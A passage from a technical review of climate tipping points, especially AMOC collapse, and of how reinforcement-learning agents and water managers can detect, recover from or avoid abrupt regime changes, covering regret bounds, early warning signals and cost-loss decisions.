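*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tests an ocean emulator on the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently. The emulator captured regional features of the temperature response in the upper ocean, though the test conditions lay within the range of its training data. Its responses to the separate influences also added up to its response to all of them together. Adding responses this way may be correct for the mid-Holocene, but it would be badly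 wrong near a fold. Raising m from 0 to 0.2 moves the lower state by 0.12, but two such increases together move it by 2.16, not the 0.24 expected if their effects added up.

Other researchers have trained models to predict the AMOC. *Memory compression and physical state augmentation favor different AMOC prediction tasks* (2026) finds that adding salinity, temperature and density differences to a model's inputs improves forecasts 20 years ahead, because a single measure of the current's strength leaves out much of the ocean's condition. Past values also help, but they only sometimes give a model enough information to run forward on its own predictions. The experiment does not estimate when the real AMOC might tip.

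There is little direct evidence about regime change, because none of these experiments trains a model before an AMOC collapse and tests it afterwards. They show that learned models often lose accuracy under gradual change, stronger extremes or abrupt forcing. The claim that these models would fail after tipping rests mainly on the mathematics, which shows how large the error can be but not how large it would be in practice.

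### When training on many climates helps

The best counter-evidence comes from policies trained on simulated futures. In *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021) trained policies for three large reservoirs in northern California on different selections from 50 climate projections, then tested them on 47 others. Across the 97 projections, average annual river flow by the end of the century ranged from about half to one and a half times its historical level.

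Training on varied scenarios helped, but the choice of scenarios mattered. In dry test climates, policies whose training included a particular group of wet scenarios ranked lowest. The most useful scenarios were those in which existing rules fell furthest short of what an operator with perfect foresight could achieve. Policies trained on 13 of these did no worse than policies trained on all 50, and training them took about 40% as much computation. The successful policies held back more water early in the irrigation season, which protected supplies as the mountain snowpack shrank.

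A policy may not need training on future conditions if it observes enough. Ekblad, Herman and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting spatial climate information to infrastructure operations using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program to operate Folsom Reservoir using maps of simulated weather and climate. They trained it on a historical period, then tested it on unseen scenarios from that period and a future one. They report that it was robust to variation among the simulations and could adapt as the climate changed, though their short account gives no figures.

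Both studies involve gradual change. A policy can learn about a new regime only if the simulator can produce one. The emulator trained at several carbon dioxide levels was coupled to a slab ocean, a simplified ocean without currents, so an AMOC collapse could not occur in its training data. Artificial forecasts have a similar limit. In *Synthetic Ensemble Forecasts*, Brodeur, Taylor and colleagues note that archives of past forecasts usually cover only 30 to 40 years, and their method can produce forecasts for many other floods. But the method copies the accuracy of existing forecasts, which may not hold after a change of regime.

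A simulator may be useful to the dam operator if it includes climates as dry as the one that tipping would bring, even if it does not reproduce the physics of tipping. The designer then has to choose what share of the training climates are dry, which in effect means assuming a probability of tipping. In the earlier example, a policy that cannot tell the regimes apart should hold water back only if more than a third of the training climates are dry. If fewer are dry, training favours the generous release, and the policy still fails after tipping. If more are dry, the policy learns to hold water back, which earns 0.6 a year in both regimes but 0.2 a year less than the generous release while the region stays wet. Adding recent refills to the state reduces this loss, because the policy can then learn to release generously in wet climates and hold water back after the reservoir repeatedly fails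 to refill.

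## How quickly can a learning agent recover from an abrupt change?

After a tipping point, an agent can keep learning from its rewards until it has a policy that suits the new regime. Learning theorists have worked out how much reward the agent loses in the process, and have proved that no method can reduce the loss below a certain level. Their results are encouraging for programs that make millions of decisions, but give very little assurance to a dam operator who sets one release rule a year and so makes only a hundred decisions in a century.

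### Measuring the loss

Dynamic regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the environment at each moment. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines it for an agent that acts in episodes, such as years, each with H steps, such as months. The regret for each episode is the expected reward of the best policy for that episode minus that of the agent's policy, and dynamic regret is the sum over all episodes.

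In the earlier dam example, a generous release earns an average of 0.8 a year in the wet regime and 0.2 in the dry one, while holding water back earns 0.6 in both. An operator who keeps up the generous release for ten years after the region turns dry has a dynamic regret of 10 × 0.4 = 4. The older measure, static regret, compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole period. An operator who held water back through fifty wet years and fifty dry ones would have no static regret, but a dynamic regret of 10 from the wet years.

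The amount of unavoidable regret depends on how much the environment changes. The variation budget, Δ, measures the total change from episode to episode, regardless of how abrupt it is. For every step, it adds the largest change in any expected reward to the largest change in the transition probabilities from any state, summed over the possible next states. If the refill probability falls abruptly from 0.8 to 0.2, the probability of failure rises by 0.6, so the transition part of the budget is 1.2. It is also 1.2 if the refill probability falls by 0.01 a year for sixty years.

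### Forgetting, restarting and detecting

The simplest remedy is to give old data less weight. Suppose the operator has fifty years of records from the wet regime when the region turns dry. Holding water back becomes the better choice once the refill probability is below 0.6. A plain average of all the records takes about 25 years to fall below that threshold. If each year counts 10% less than the year after it, the average takes about four years. But with this weighting, three failed refills in a row can push the estimate below 0.6 while the region is still wet.

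*Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (Russac, Vernade and Cappé, 2019) presents a learning algorithm that gives older data less weight. The algorithm predicts each action's reward from the weighted data, adds a margin for uncertainty and takes the action with the highest total. The margin leads it to try actions with little data. The best rate for reducing the weights depends on how much the environment will change in total, which a dam operator near a climate tipping point does not know.

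Another approach is to restart on a schedule. Mao and colleagues divide the episodes into blocks of equal length. At the start of each block, their algorithm erases its records and sets its estimate of every action's value to the maximum possible. It then takes the action with the highest estimate and lowers the estimates as results come in. Untried actions keep their high estimates, so the algorithm soon tries them. In a simulation with abrupt changes, it earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts. The best block length again depends on the variation budget. A second version learns the length by trying several, but has higher regret.

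Some agents restart only when they detect a change. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) adds a change detector to an ordinary learning algorithm. At regular intervals, the method interrupts the algorithm for an episode of random actions and uses the results only to look for changes. It keeps a separate record for each combination of state, action and step. After each new entry, it splits the record at every possible point and checks whether separate averages for the two parts fit the data much better than a single average. If they do, it erases everything and starts again. In tests of 50,000 episodes in each of ten environments, some with hundreds of changes, it earned more reward than all the methods it was compared with.

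Such a detector is rather slow for the dam. With fifty wet years on record and the threshold from those experiments set for a century, a typical run of dry years triggers it after about 14 years. The cumulative sum test described earlier takes about four and a half years, but it uses both refill probabilities and allows more false alarms.

Proofs about such methods can also be a poor guide to how they work in practice. MASTER, published in 2021, seemed to achieve the best possible rate without advance knowledge of the changes. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that MASTER's detector cannot trigger in fewer than 1.24 billion steps, which is over three million years of daily decisions. They later found an error in the original proof for MASTER that, as far as they know, nobody can repair.

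### The least any method can lose

The standard rates can be derived with a short calculation. Suppose that, ignoring constants, an agent loses √W in reward while learning a good policy from scratch in a stationary period of W decisions, as in many standard problems. If it restarts every W decisions over a total of T, it incurs this loss T/W times, or T/√W in all. It also loses up to about WΔ because the environment changes between restarts. The total loss is smallest when W = (T/(2Δ))^(2/3), where it is proportional to Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3).

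Mao and colleagues prove that no method can escape this rate in every environment. For any algorithm, some changing Markov decision process causes a dynamic regret of at least a constant times

S^(1/3) A^(1/3) Δ^(1/3) H^(2/3) T^(2/3)

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, Δ the variation budget, H the number of steps per episode and T the total number of steps. The proof divides time into segments and gives the agent a new, difficult problem in each, so nothing it learned earlier helps. With a fixed Δ, the agent needs eight times as many steps to halve its average loss.

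A few abrupt changes are easier to handle than this worst case. If the environment changes N times and the agent restarts at exactly the right moments, it loses √(T/(N + 1)) in each of the N + 1 periods, for a total of √((N + 1)T). For Markov decision processes, *DARLING* gives a lower bound on the total loss of a constant times √(SAH³NT), where T now counts episodes instead of steps. With N fixed, the agent needs only four times as many episodes to halve its average loss.

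The table gives the results of the two simple calculations for rewards between 0 and 1, assuming Δ = 1 for the scheduled restarts and one change for the perfectly timed restart.

| Decisions | Best restart period | Average loss, scheduled restarts | Average loss, one perfectly timed restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 292 | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 0.02 | 0.0014 |

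A program that makes a million decisions loses almost nothing either way. One that makes a hundred could lose 41% of the largest possible reward through scheduled restarts, about as much as the operator loses each year by keeping the wrong release rule.

The theory is less favourable still for an agent that cares about risk as well as the average outcome. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Jin and Lavaei, 2022) derives a lower bound that grows exponentially with the product of the strength of the agent's attitude to risk and the length of an episode. When that product is 6, the bound is about 13 times as high as for an agent that is indifferent to risk.

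### The price of watchfulness

So far, the operator has learned about the change without trying, because failed refills are easy to see. But a change can also improve an option that the agent no longer uses. A farmer who gave up a crop years ago will not learn that the new climate suits it unless someone plants it again.

If the farmer has a 5% chance of testing the old crop each year, the first informative test comes after 20 years on average, and there is a 36% chance of no test in the first 20 years. If the tests are split equally among four discarded crops, the average wait for a test of the right one is 80 years.

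In October 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, worked out the trade-off behind this example. The setting is a bandit problem, meaning repeated choice among options without any states. Each discarded option is worse than the current one by a known amount g, and at a hidden moment one of them may become better by g. If the agent tests with probability p in each of T decisions, testing costs gpT when nothing changes. With n discarded options, finding the improved one takes n/p decisions on average, each of which costs another g. The total after a change is therefore at most

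gpT + g × min(T, n/p)

The table shows a century of yearly decisions with one discarded option. Losses are in units of g, the yearly difference between the two options.

| Years with a test | Average wait | Cost if nothing changes | Highest expected cost after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 2 | 52 |
| 5% | 20 years | 5 | 25 |
| 10% | 10 years | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 5 years | 20 | 25 |

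Zhang also proves that a cleverer policy can improve on this trade-off only by a constant factor. If an agent's expected regret is r₀ when nothing changes, and r₀ is at most gn(T − 1)/2, then for some hidden change its regret is at least

g²n(T − 1) / (8(r₀ + gn))

An agent that spends almost nothing on testing must therefore accept a loss that grows nearly in proportion to T.

Unlike most results in this field, the theorem covers short horizons, since it requires 16 decisions per option, or 32 for the farmer's two crops. But its constants are loose. For an agent that tests in 5% of years, the lower bound on the loss after a change is only about 2, while the upper limit in the table is 25.

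The theorem also assumes rewards without noise, so a single test is conclusive. Real harvests vary, so the farmer would need several tests. But a farmer who can plant the old crop on 5% of the land every year loses the same amount on average and gets a result at the first harvest. Small trials avoid much of the loss that comes with watching for a change, but they aren't possible for some decisions, such as whether a water authority should build a dam.

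### Do the guarantees cover a climate tipping point?

The main obstacle is the number of decisions these bounds require. Suppose a dam has ten water levels, and each month the operator chooses one of five releases. If the refill probability falls by 0.6 in every month of the year, Δ is 12 × 1.2 = 14.4. The expression in Mao and colleagues' lower bound then exceeds the largest possible loss until T reaches SAΔH², which is about 104,000 months, or 8,600 years. The guarantee for the simpler version of their algorithm also requires T to be at least of this order. The sharper version first needs about SAH⁶ visits to a water level in a given month of the year, which would take about 150 million years.

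The guarantee for *DARLING*, which restarts when it detects a change, also requires changes to be far enough apart for the detector to collect samples before and after each one. For the same dam, collecting ten samples of every combination would take roughly 10,000 years, given one probing year every ten years and a 5% chance of reaching the rarest water level. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires detectable, well-separated changes. Tipping points that follow one another closely would violate this condition. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) studies what agents lose when they miss such changes or confuse one with another.

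These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Almost all the *DARLING* experiments violated them, and the method still outperformed the alternatives. But the agents in those experiments had 50,000 episodes to recover from mistakes.

The *DARLING* guarantee also requires that random actions can lead to every state with at least some fixed probability, before and after each change. Irreversible tipping breaks this condition if the analyst includes the regime in the state, because no action leads back to the wet regime. If the state is only the water level, tipping changes the transition probabilities, and every level may remain reachable. The guarantee then covers how well the agent adapts to the dry regime, but not the loss of the wet one.

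For an agent that runs continuously, without episodes, the known limits on regret grow with the diameter, which is the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the fastest route. If regrowing an ice sheet takes 10,000 years, the diameter is at least 10,000 years. If the ice sheet can never regrow, the diameter is infinite and the limits no longer restrict how large regret can be.

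*Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) assumes that real environments do not normally change too abruptly. Its formal condition is weaker, requiring only that the accumulated change stay below some constant multiplied by an exponential function of time. A single jump of 1.2 satisfies this condition if the constant is 1.2 or more. The guarantee therefore still holds after a tipping point, although a larger jump loosens it. A tipping point would be a bigger problem for the method itself, because it forecasts future values by combining past ones, and such forecasts can fail badly, as the fold equation showed.

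Dynamic regret also leaves out the loss from causing a collapse. Mao and colleagues assume that an opponent chooses the starting state of each episode in advance, regardless of what the agent has done. They then compare the agent with the best policy for the environment as it is in that episode. Suppose an operator's own actions turn the region dry after ten years, and the operator immediately switches to holding water back. Over the remaining 90 years of the century, the operator earns 0.6 a year instead of the 0.8 available in the wet regime, a total loss of 18. The dynamic regret for those years is zero, because holding water back is the best policy in a dry region.

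### Neural networks that stop learning

The guarantees concern algorithms that store a value for each state or use simple formulas. Many modern agents use neural networks, which can gradually lose the ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) lists possible signs of it from earlier research, including inactive units and connection weights that keep growing.

Abrupt change appears to worsen plasticity loss. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained networks on sequences of tasks and varied only how suddenly each task replaced the last. Networks lost much less plasticity when the change was gradual. They argue that training settles a network into a solution that suits the old task. If the task changes slowly, the solution can change with it, but after a sudden change the network may be stuck in a poor one.

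Their experiments also suggest a remedy. Even if the real change is abrupt, the trainer can mix old and new data and gradually raise the share of new data. For example, a dam operator could retrain a program on simulated climates that become drier in stages.

Periodically resetting the network can also help. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, trained programs to control simulated walking and running bodies from noisy measurements. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps improved results on the two harder tasks, and the advantage grew with the noise. But the tasks did not change, and runaway estimates of future reward were the main cause of failure in the hardest cases.

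*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) tested agents on arcade games that kept changing, and those trained with its plasticity-preserving method earned more reward than those with standard training. In one set of tests, agents practised each game for 15 million steps at a time. A dam operator can give a program that much practice only in a simulator, where the operator can also train a new network from scratch. Loss of plasticity is therefore probably a smaller obstacle to recovering from a tipping point than the lack of data about the new regime.

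### Recognising a regime instead of learning it

An agent recovers much faster if it already has a policy for the new regime and only has to recognise that the regime has changed. Russac and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, which keeps a pool of models, uses the one that currently predicts best, and adds a new one when none predicts well.

Suppose the dam operator has prepared release rules for both regimes and always gives the dry one a probability of at least 1%. A failed refill is four times as likely in the dry regime as in the wet one, so each failure multiplies the odds of the dry regime by four, and each success divides them by four. Starting from 1%, three failures in a row raise the probability to 39%, above the one-third threshold found earlier for holding water back. After a real change, the operator switches rules in about four and a half years on average, the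 same delay as with the cumulative sum test, and has nothing further to learn.

The agent recovers this quickly only if it has prepared for roughly the right regime. If the refill probability falls to 0.4 instead of the expected 0.2, the same rule takes about eight years. If tipping brings floods instead of drought, the reservoir keeps filling, and the evidence favours the wet-regime rule even though both rules may be unsafe.

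## Can an agent see a tipping point coming?

The learning methods discussed so far help only after the dynamics have changed. An agent that knew a tipping point was near could prepare a policy for the new regime or build defences in advance. Most warning methods rely on signs that a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances.

### Slower recovery near a threshold

Let u be a system's distance from its stable state. For small disturbances,

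du/dt = −ku + noise

where k is the recovery rate. Without noise, a fraction exp(−k) of a disturbance remains after one year. With noise, exp(−k) is also the correlation between values in successive years, because that share of each year's deviation carries over to the next. Random noise of strength σ adds σ² to the variance each year, while recovery removes it at a rate of 2k times the existing variance. The two effects balance when the variance is σ²/(2k).

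Near a fold, the valley flattens and the recovery rate k approaches zero, which is called critical slowing down. If k falls from 1 to 0.1 a year, the correlation between values one year apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold. An observer can calculate both from past records without knowing the system's equation or its threshold, which makes the method attractive.

In the fold equation used throughout, k equals 3x² − 1 at the lower stable state. The threshold is at m = 0.385.

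| m | Recovery rate k | Correlation over one time unit | Variance compared with m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

Most of the signal appears near the threshold. At m = 0.30, the system is more than three quarters of the way there, but the variance has only slightly more than doubled.

Detecting the change also takes long records. Suppose k halves from 1 to 0.5 a year, so that the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.61. Estimated from fifty yearly values, these correlations have typical errors of about 0.13 and 0.11, so a difference this large could easily be chance. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found that the signals provided up to 250 years' warning in a full climate model, but only after about 550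 years of monitoring.

Maps can partly make up for short records. Fang and colleagues explain that neighbouring places become more alike when a system recovers slowly, and that a few satellite images may be enough to measure this.

### Tipping without a signal, and a signal without tipping

Recovery slows before a fold that the system approaches gradually. Noise-induced tipping may come without this warning, because a random push can carry the system over the ridge while k is still high. Rate-induced tipping may also come without it. In the exact example, the valley moves but keeps its shape, so the recovery rate is 2√m at every fixed value of L. If L suddenly starts to rise faster than the critical rate, the system tips without any earlier slowdown.

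Noisy systems sometimes give a different warning called flickering, jumping back and forth between regimes before settling in the new one. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* describes flickering before two ancient shifts from a wet to a dry climate in Africa. Extreme events lasting 20 to 80 years began more than a thousand years before the final change. A dam operator might reasonably mistake an event that long for the new regime.

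Even at a fold, warning signs can appear too late if conditions change quickly. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated a fold 10,000 times with a fast-moving control parameter. Variance and correlation rose sharply just before the system tipped, but long after it had passed the threshold. The rise was clear in the average over all the simulations, but a real observer has only one record and must remove its trend first, which makes the signal much weaker.

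False alarms are also possible. In the equation dx/dt = −x³ + m, which has a single regime, k equals 3x². As m rises from −1 to −0.001, k falls from 3 to 0.03. An observer would see variance rise a hundredfold before a change that is steep but fully reversible. Fang and colleagues describe another kind of false alarm, in which a tipping element that is losing stability passes its slow fluctuations to a second element that is far from its own threshold.

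Observers may also measure the wrong quantity. According to Lohmann, the strength of the AMOC gives no early warning of collapse in several models, even though it differs clearly between the two regimes. And a real slowdown in a system's recovery from disturbances may precede only a minor shift. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet, for example, have found stable states in which only the northern or the southern part has collapsed.

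Scientists need a realistic model of the system to find out whether a statistical warning signal really comes from slowing down, and what would follow if it does. Lohmann calls this a catch-22, because statistical warnings appeal to scientists by seeming to require no such model.

### A date for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation

*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) is the best-known attempt to forecast a tipping point from slowing down. Instruments have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used monthly sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 instead. They took the temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic that receives heat from the AMOC, and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. Measured over moving 50-year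 windows, both the variance and the autocorrelation of this index have exceeded their earlier range since about 1970.

To estimate a tipping date, they assumed that the AMOC is approaching a fold and that its control parameter has moved towards the threshold at a steady rate since 1924. Near a fold, k² is proportional to the distance left to the threshold, so k² should fall in a straight line and reach zero at the tipping point. Estimating k² from the variance gave a tipping date of 2057. Their preferred method, which finds the version of the model that makes the whole record most probable, gave 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037–2109.

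The interval was originally 2025–2095. *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2024), an archive of the revised code, attributes an eight-year change in the estimated date to a programming error. The journal published the *Author Correction* in August 2025.

The forecast extrapolates a long way from a modest observed change. On the fitted line, k falls from about 3.1 per year in 1924 to 2.1 in 1995, the middle of the last 50-year window. This fall corresponds to a rise in variance of about half. The line does not reach zero for another six decades.

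In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the assumptions are wrong. They simulated 10,000 records from a system that cannot tip, adding a trend and noise that became more strongly correlated over time. The Ditlevsens' preferred method gave a tipping date for every record. Another method, which extends the trend in correlation, gave a false date for about three quarters of them.

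Ben-Yami and colleagues also question the assumption that a tipping point is approached steadily. Carbon dioxide's warming effect depends on the logarithm of its concentration, which has risen roughly in a straight line since 1850. That trend continues in only one of the standard scenarios, which has extreme emissions.

A follow-up, *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* (Morr, Boers and colleagues, 2026), replaced the Ditlevsens' equation, which always contains a threshold, with a cubic equation that may or may not contain one. The cubic equation fitted the record at least as well, but predicted a smooth decline without tipping. The team then applied the original method to 1,000 records simulated from this smooth decline. The estimated tipping dates clustered around the middle of this century, much like the original forecast.

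Other choices also move the date. The first two rows below come from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, and the others from Morr and colleagues.

| Choice | Estimated date (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Subtract twice the global average temperature | 2065 (2037–2109) |
| Subtract the global average once | 2123 (2075–2288) |
| Remove a penalty that favours certain parameter values | interval 2042–5108 |
| Use a different temperature index, the dipole index | centuries to millennia ahead |
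| Use the cubic equation | no tipping |

Gaps in the data may create part of the signal. Ships took few measurements in the early decades, and the method used to fill the gaps pulls uncertain values towards the average. This makes early temperatures look too steady, so the variance appears to rise as measurements increase. When Morr and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other temperature datasets, the estimated dates spread over thousands of years. When they corrected how the index weights different areas and treats sea ice, the rise in variance and correlation was no longer statistically significant.

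The most serious objection comes from the cubic equation, because the same record supports both a collapse and a smooth decline. The criticism of the confidence interval is somewhat weaker. Morr and colleagues show that the procedure can miss the true date far more often than 5% of the time, but the problem appears to shrink for parameter values close to the Ditlevsens' estimates. Neither critique shows that the AMOC is safe, and Morr and colleagues leave open the possibility that it has already lost stability.

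Researchers still disagree about the evidence. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) takes the signals as evidence that the circulation is nearing a tipping point, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the circulation has weakened.

### The experts' verdict

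Participants in the June 2026 workshop concluded that statistical early warnings are not yet fit for use on the real ocean, partly because they worried about false alarms. According to MacGilchrist and colleagues, participants also thought the statistics were not informative enough without a deeper physical understanding of the ocean. In their view, it is unknown whether such methods can reliably quantify the risk of tipping.

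Lohmann also points out that nobody has observed a human-caused collapse of a major tipping element, so climate forecasters cannot test their methods on many past events, as forecasters of earthquakes or market crashes can. Confidence in a climate warning therefore has to come mostly from theory and models.

The verdict seems right for forecasts of when tipping will happen, but slowing down could still be one of several lines of evidence. Lohmann suggests using realistic models to find which measurements should change before tipping, checking that these changes fit the known feedbacks, and only then looking for them in observations.

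### Watching the physics

Physical indicators track the process that would cause the collapse. One is the surface buoyancy flux, which measures how much heat and fresh water passing through the sea surface lighten the water. A negative flux over the North Atlantic means that the surface water is becoming denser overall and can sink. In the carbon dioxide experiment described earlier, van Westen and colleagues found that the flux turned positive at the start of the collapse in both fast runs, as it did in the intermediate and high emissions scenarios. It became more negative in the slow run, in which the AMOC survived.

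This indicator distinguishes runs that reached the same temperature at different speeds, which a warming threshold cannot do. But it marks the start of a collapse and does not predict one. It is useful in practice because, in that model, the current takes about a century to nearly disappear after dense-water formation fails. All these runs used the same model with the same large freshwater correction.

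Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, proposed measuring how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. If the circulation removes fresh water from the Atlantic, the salt feedback described earlier amplifies any weakening. In their simulation, this transport reached a minimum before the AMOC collapsed, while statistical signals depended on which years the analyst included. Reconstructions that combine observations with models suggested that the real AMOC is moving towards tipping.

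The Gulf Stream may provide a more visible sign. In a detailed ocean model used in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the current moved 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites show a northward trend near Cape Hatteras, on the US east coast, between 1993 and 2024, but a gradual trend is much weaker evidence than the sudden jump in the model, and the Gulf Stream could also move for other reasons.

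Both simulations caused the collapse by adding fresh water, so researchers still need to test the indicators in models driven by carbon dioxide. But the buoyancy flux has passed that test in one model.

### Warnings learned by machines

Machine-learning programs can search for patterns that variance and correlation miss. A classifier learns from many simulated records, some of which end in tipping, and then estimates the chance that a new record will end the same way. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* applies this approach with a neural network trained on simulated phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in the collective state of many interacting parts. Researchers hope that very different systems behave alike near a threshold, so that a program trained on simulated examples will also recognise real ones.

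*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that machine learning can detect tipping points in artificial data, but that researchers have hardly tested it on real data. Error rates from simulations are therefore a poor guide to how often a program would be wrong about the AMOC. Lohmann adds that the climate could have many more regimes than the observational record contains. A classifier can only assign a record to kinds of behaviour that are in its training data.

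The mix of training examples also affects the result. Suppose half the training records end in tipping, and the program gives a new record a 90% chance of tipping. The pattern in that record is then nine times as common before tipping as otherwise. If only 5% of the real systems are approaching a threshold, the correct chance is 32%, because the odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19. A user who accepted the 90% would greatly overestimate the risk, even if the program worked perfectly on its test data.

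Researchers are now trying to rely less on artificial examples by building physical laws into the programs or making it easier to inspect how they work. Fang and colleagues consider both approaches promising. Lohmann describes other methods that use many variables at once to estimate a system's slowest pattern of recovery. With these, researchers don't have to guess in advance which single measurement will slow down, but they still need to extend the methods to systems under rapid forcing.

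The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, runs a Forecasting Tipping Points programme that aims to build an early warning system from new observations, models and statistical methods. The programme focuses on the Greenland ice sheet and the subpolar gyre. ARIA also funded the critique by Morr and colleagues. The programme's most lasting contribution may be better observations, since the workshop called for an ocean monitoring system that funders can afford to run for as long as detection takes.

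### What an imperfect warning is worth

A warning can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose a protective measure costs C and would avoid a loss of L if tipping occurs. With a probability p of tipping, the measure avoids an expected loss of pL. It is therefore worth taking when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

This cost–loss rule applies to an agent that cares about average outcomes and whose measures, such as building reservoirs, do not change the chance of tipping.

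Suppose a water authority can build extra storage for £10 million. If the region tips into a dry regime within thirty years, the storage will prevent £100 million of losses. Otherwise it will be useless. The authority should build if the chance of tipping exceeds 10%. It currently estimates the chance at 5%, so it should not build yet.

Suppose an alarm goes off in 80% of cases when tipping is coming and 20% of cases when it is not. The chance of a correct alarm is 4%, and the chance of a false alarm is 19%. After an alarm, the probability of tipping is 4/23, or about 17%. The authority should build, even though about five out of six alarms are false.

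Lead time can reverse this conclusion. If the storage takes twenty years to build and half of the correct alarms come too late, building after an alarm avoids only £50 million on average when tipping occurs. The probability of tipping needed to justify building therefore rises to 20%, and the authority should ignore the alarm.

| Strategy | Expected cost of building (£ million) | Expected loss that storage could have avoided (£ million) | Total (£ million) |
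|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Build now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Build after an alarm, always in time | 2.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Build after an alarm, half the time too late | 2.3 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Build after a perfect warning | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In this example, the alarm is useful only if at least 58% of correct alarms come early enough. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* also emphasises that managers need to detect a coming transition early enough to avoid it. A method that confirms a threshold only after the system has crossed it may be useful to a scientist but not to the water authority.

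The authority can also shorten the time it needs by preparing designs and permits in advance. If 80% of correct alarms then came early enough, the total expected cost would fall to £4.1 million. That is £0.9 million less than never building, so the authority could spend up to that amount on preparation.

The case for a cheap measure depends much less on the quality of the warning. A measure that cost £1 million and avoided the same £100 million of losses would be worthwhile at any probability of tipping above 1%. That probability is still about 1.3% when no alarm has gone off, so the authority should take the measure with or without an alarm.

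## What should an agent do when its own actions can cause the tipping?

The water authority could prepare for a dry regime but could not change the chance of one. In contrast, a government that sets emission limits, or a fleet that fishes a shrinking stock, helps determine whether the system tips. Such an agent has to weigh the extra reward from emitting or fishing more against the loss a collapse would bring, usually without knowing how likely a collapse is.

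### Two states and two actions

*When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) models this choice as a very small Markov decision process in which the environment is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, a cautious action gives a modest reward and never causes a collapse. A risky action gives a larger reward, but each year it tips the environment into the degraded state with collapse probability δ, and the agent gets no reward in a year when that happens. The agent also gets no reward in the degraded state, where the environment can recover only if the agent acts cautiously, with probability ρ each year. For the climate, the risky action represents business-as-usual emissions and the cautious action represents reduced emissions.

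Only two policies are worth comparing. The risky policy takes the risky action while the environment is prosperous, and the cautious policy never takes it. Both act cautiously after a collapse.

Let the risky reward be 1 and the cautious reward 0.5. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, scaled so that earning 1 every year is worth 1. The cautious policy is then worth 0.5 in the prosperous state. The value of the risky policy, V_p in the prosperous state and V_d in the degraded one, follows from two equations:

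V_p = (1 − δ)[(1 − γ) + γV_p] + δγV_d

V_d = γ[ρV_p + (1 − ρ)V_d]

Here γ is the discount factor. Solving them gives

V_p = (1 − δ)(1 − γ(1 − ρ)) / (1 − γ(1 − δ − ρ))

With γ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.2, this equals 0.24(1 − δ)/(0.24 + 0.95δ), which falls to 0.5 when δ is about 0.168. The risky policy is better than the cautious one only when the collapse probability δ is below this value. If the environment can never recover, the break-even value of δ drops to about 0.048.

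| Discount factor | Planning horizon (years) | Break-even δ, recovery probability 0.2 | Break-even δ, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.192 | 0.091 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.168 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.148 | 0.010 |

Planning further ahead has little effect on how much risk an agent tolerates when a collapse is easy to reverse. When the collapse is permanent, an agent with a 100-year horizon tolerates only about a ninth of the risk that an agent with a 10-year horizon does.

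Without recovery, the break-even condition also has a simple form. The risky policy is better only if the average number of good years before a collapse, (1 − δ)/δ, exceeds

horizon × cautious reward / (risky reward − cautious reward)

When the cautious action earns half as much as the risky one, an agent should take the risk if the expected time before tipping is longer than its planning horizon. For example, an agent that looks 20 years ahead should take the risk if it expects more than 20 good years before tipping.

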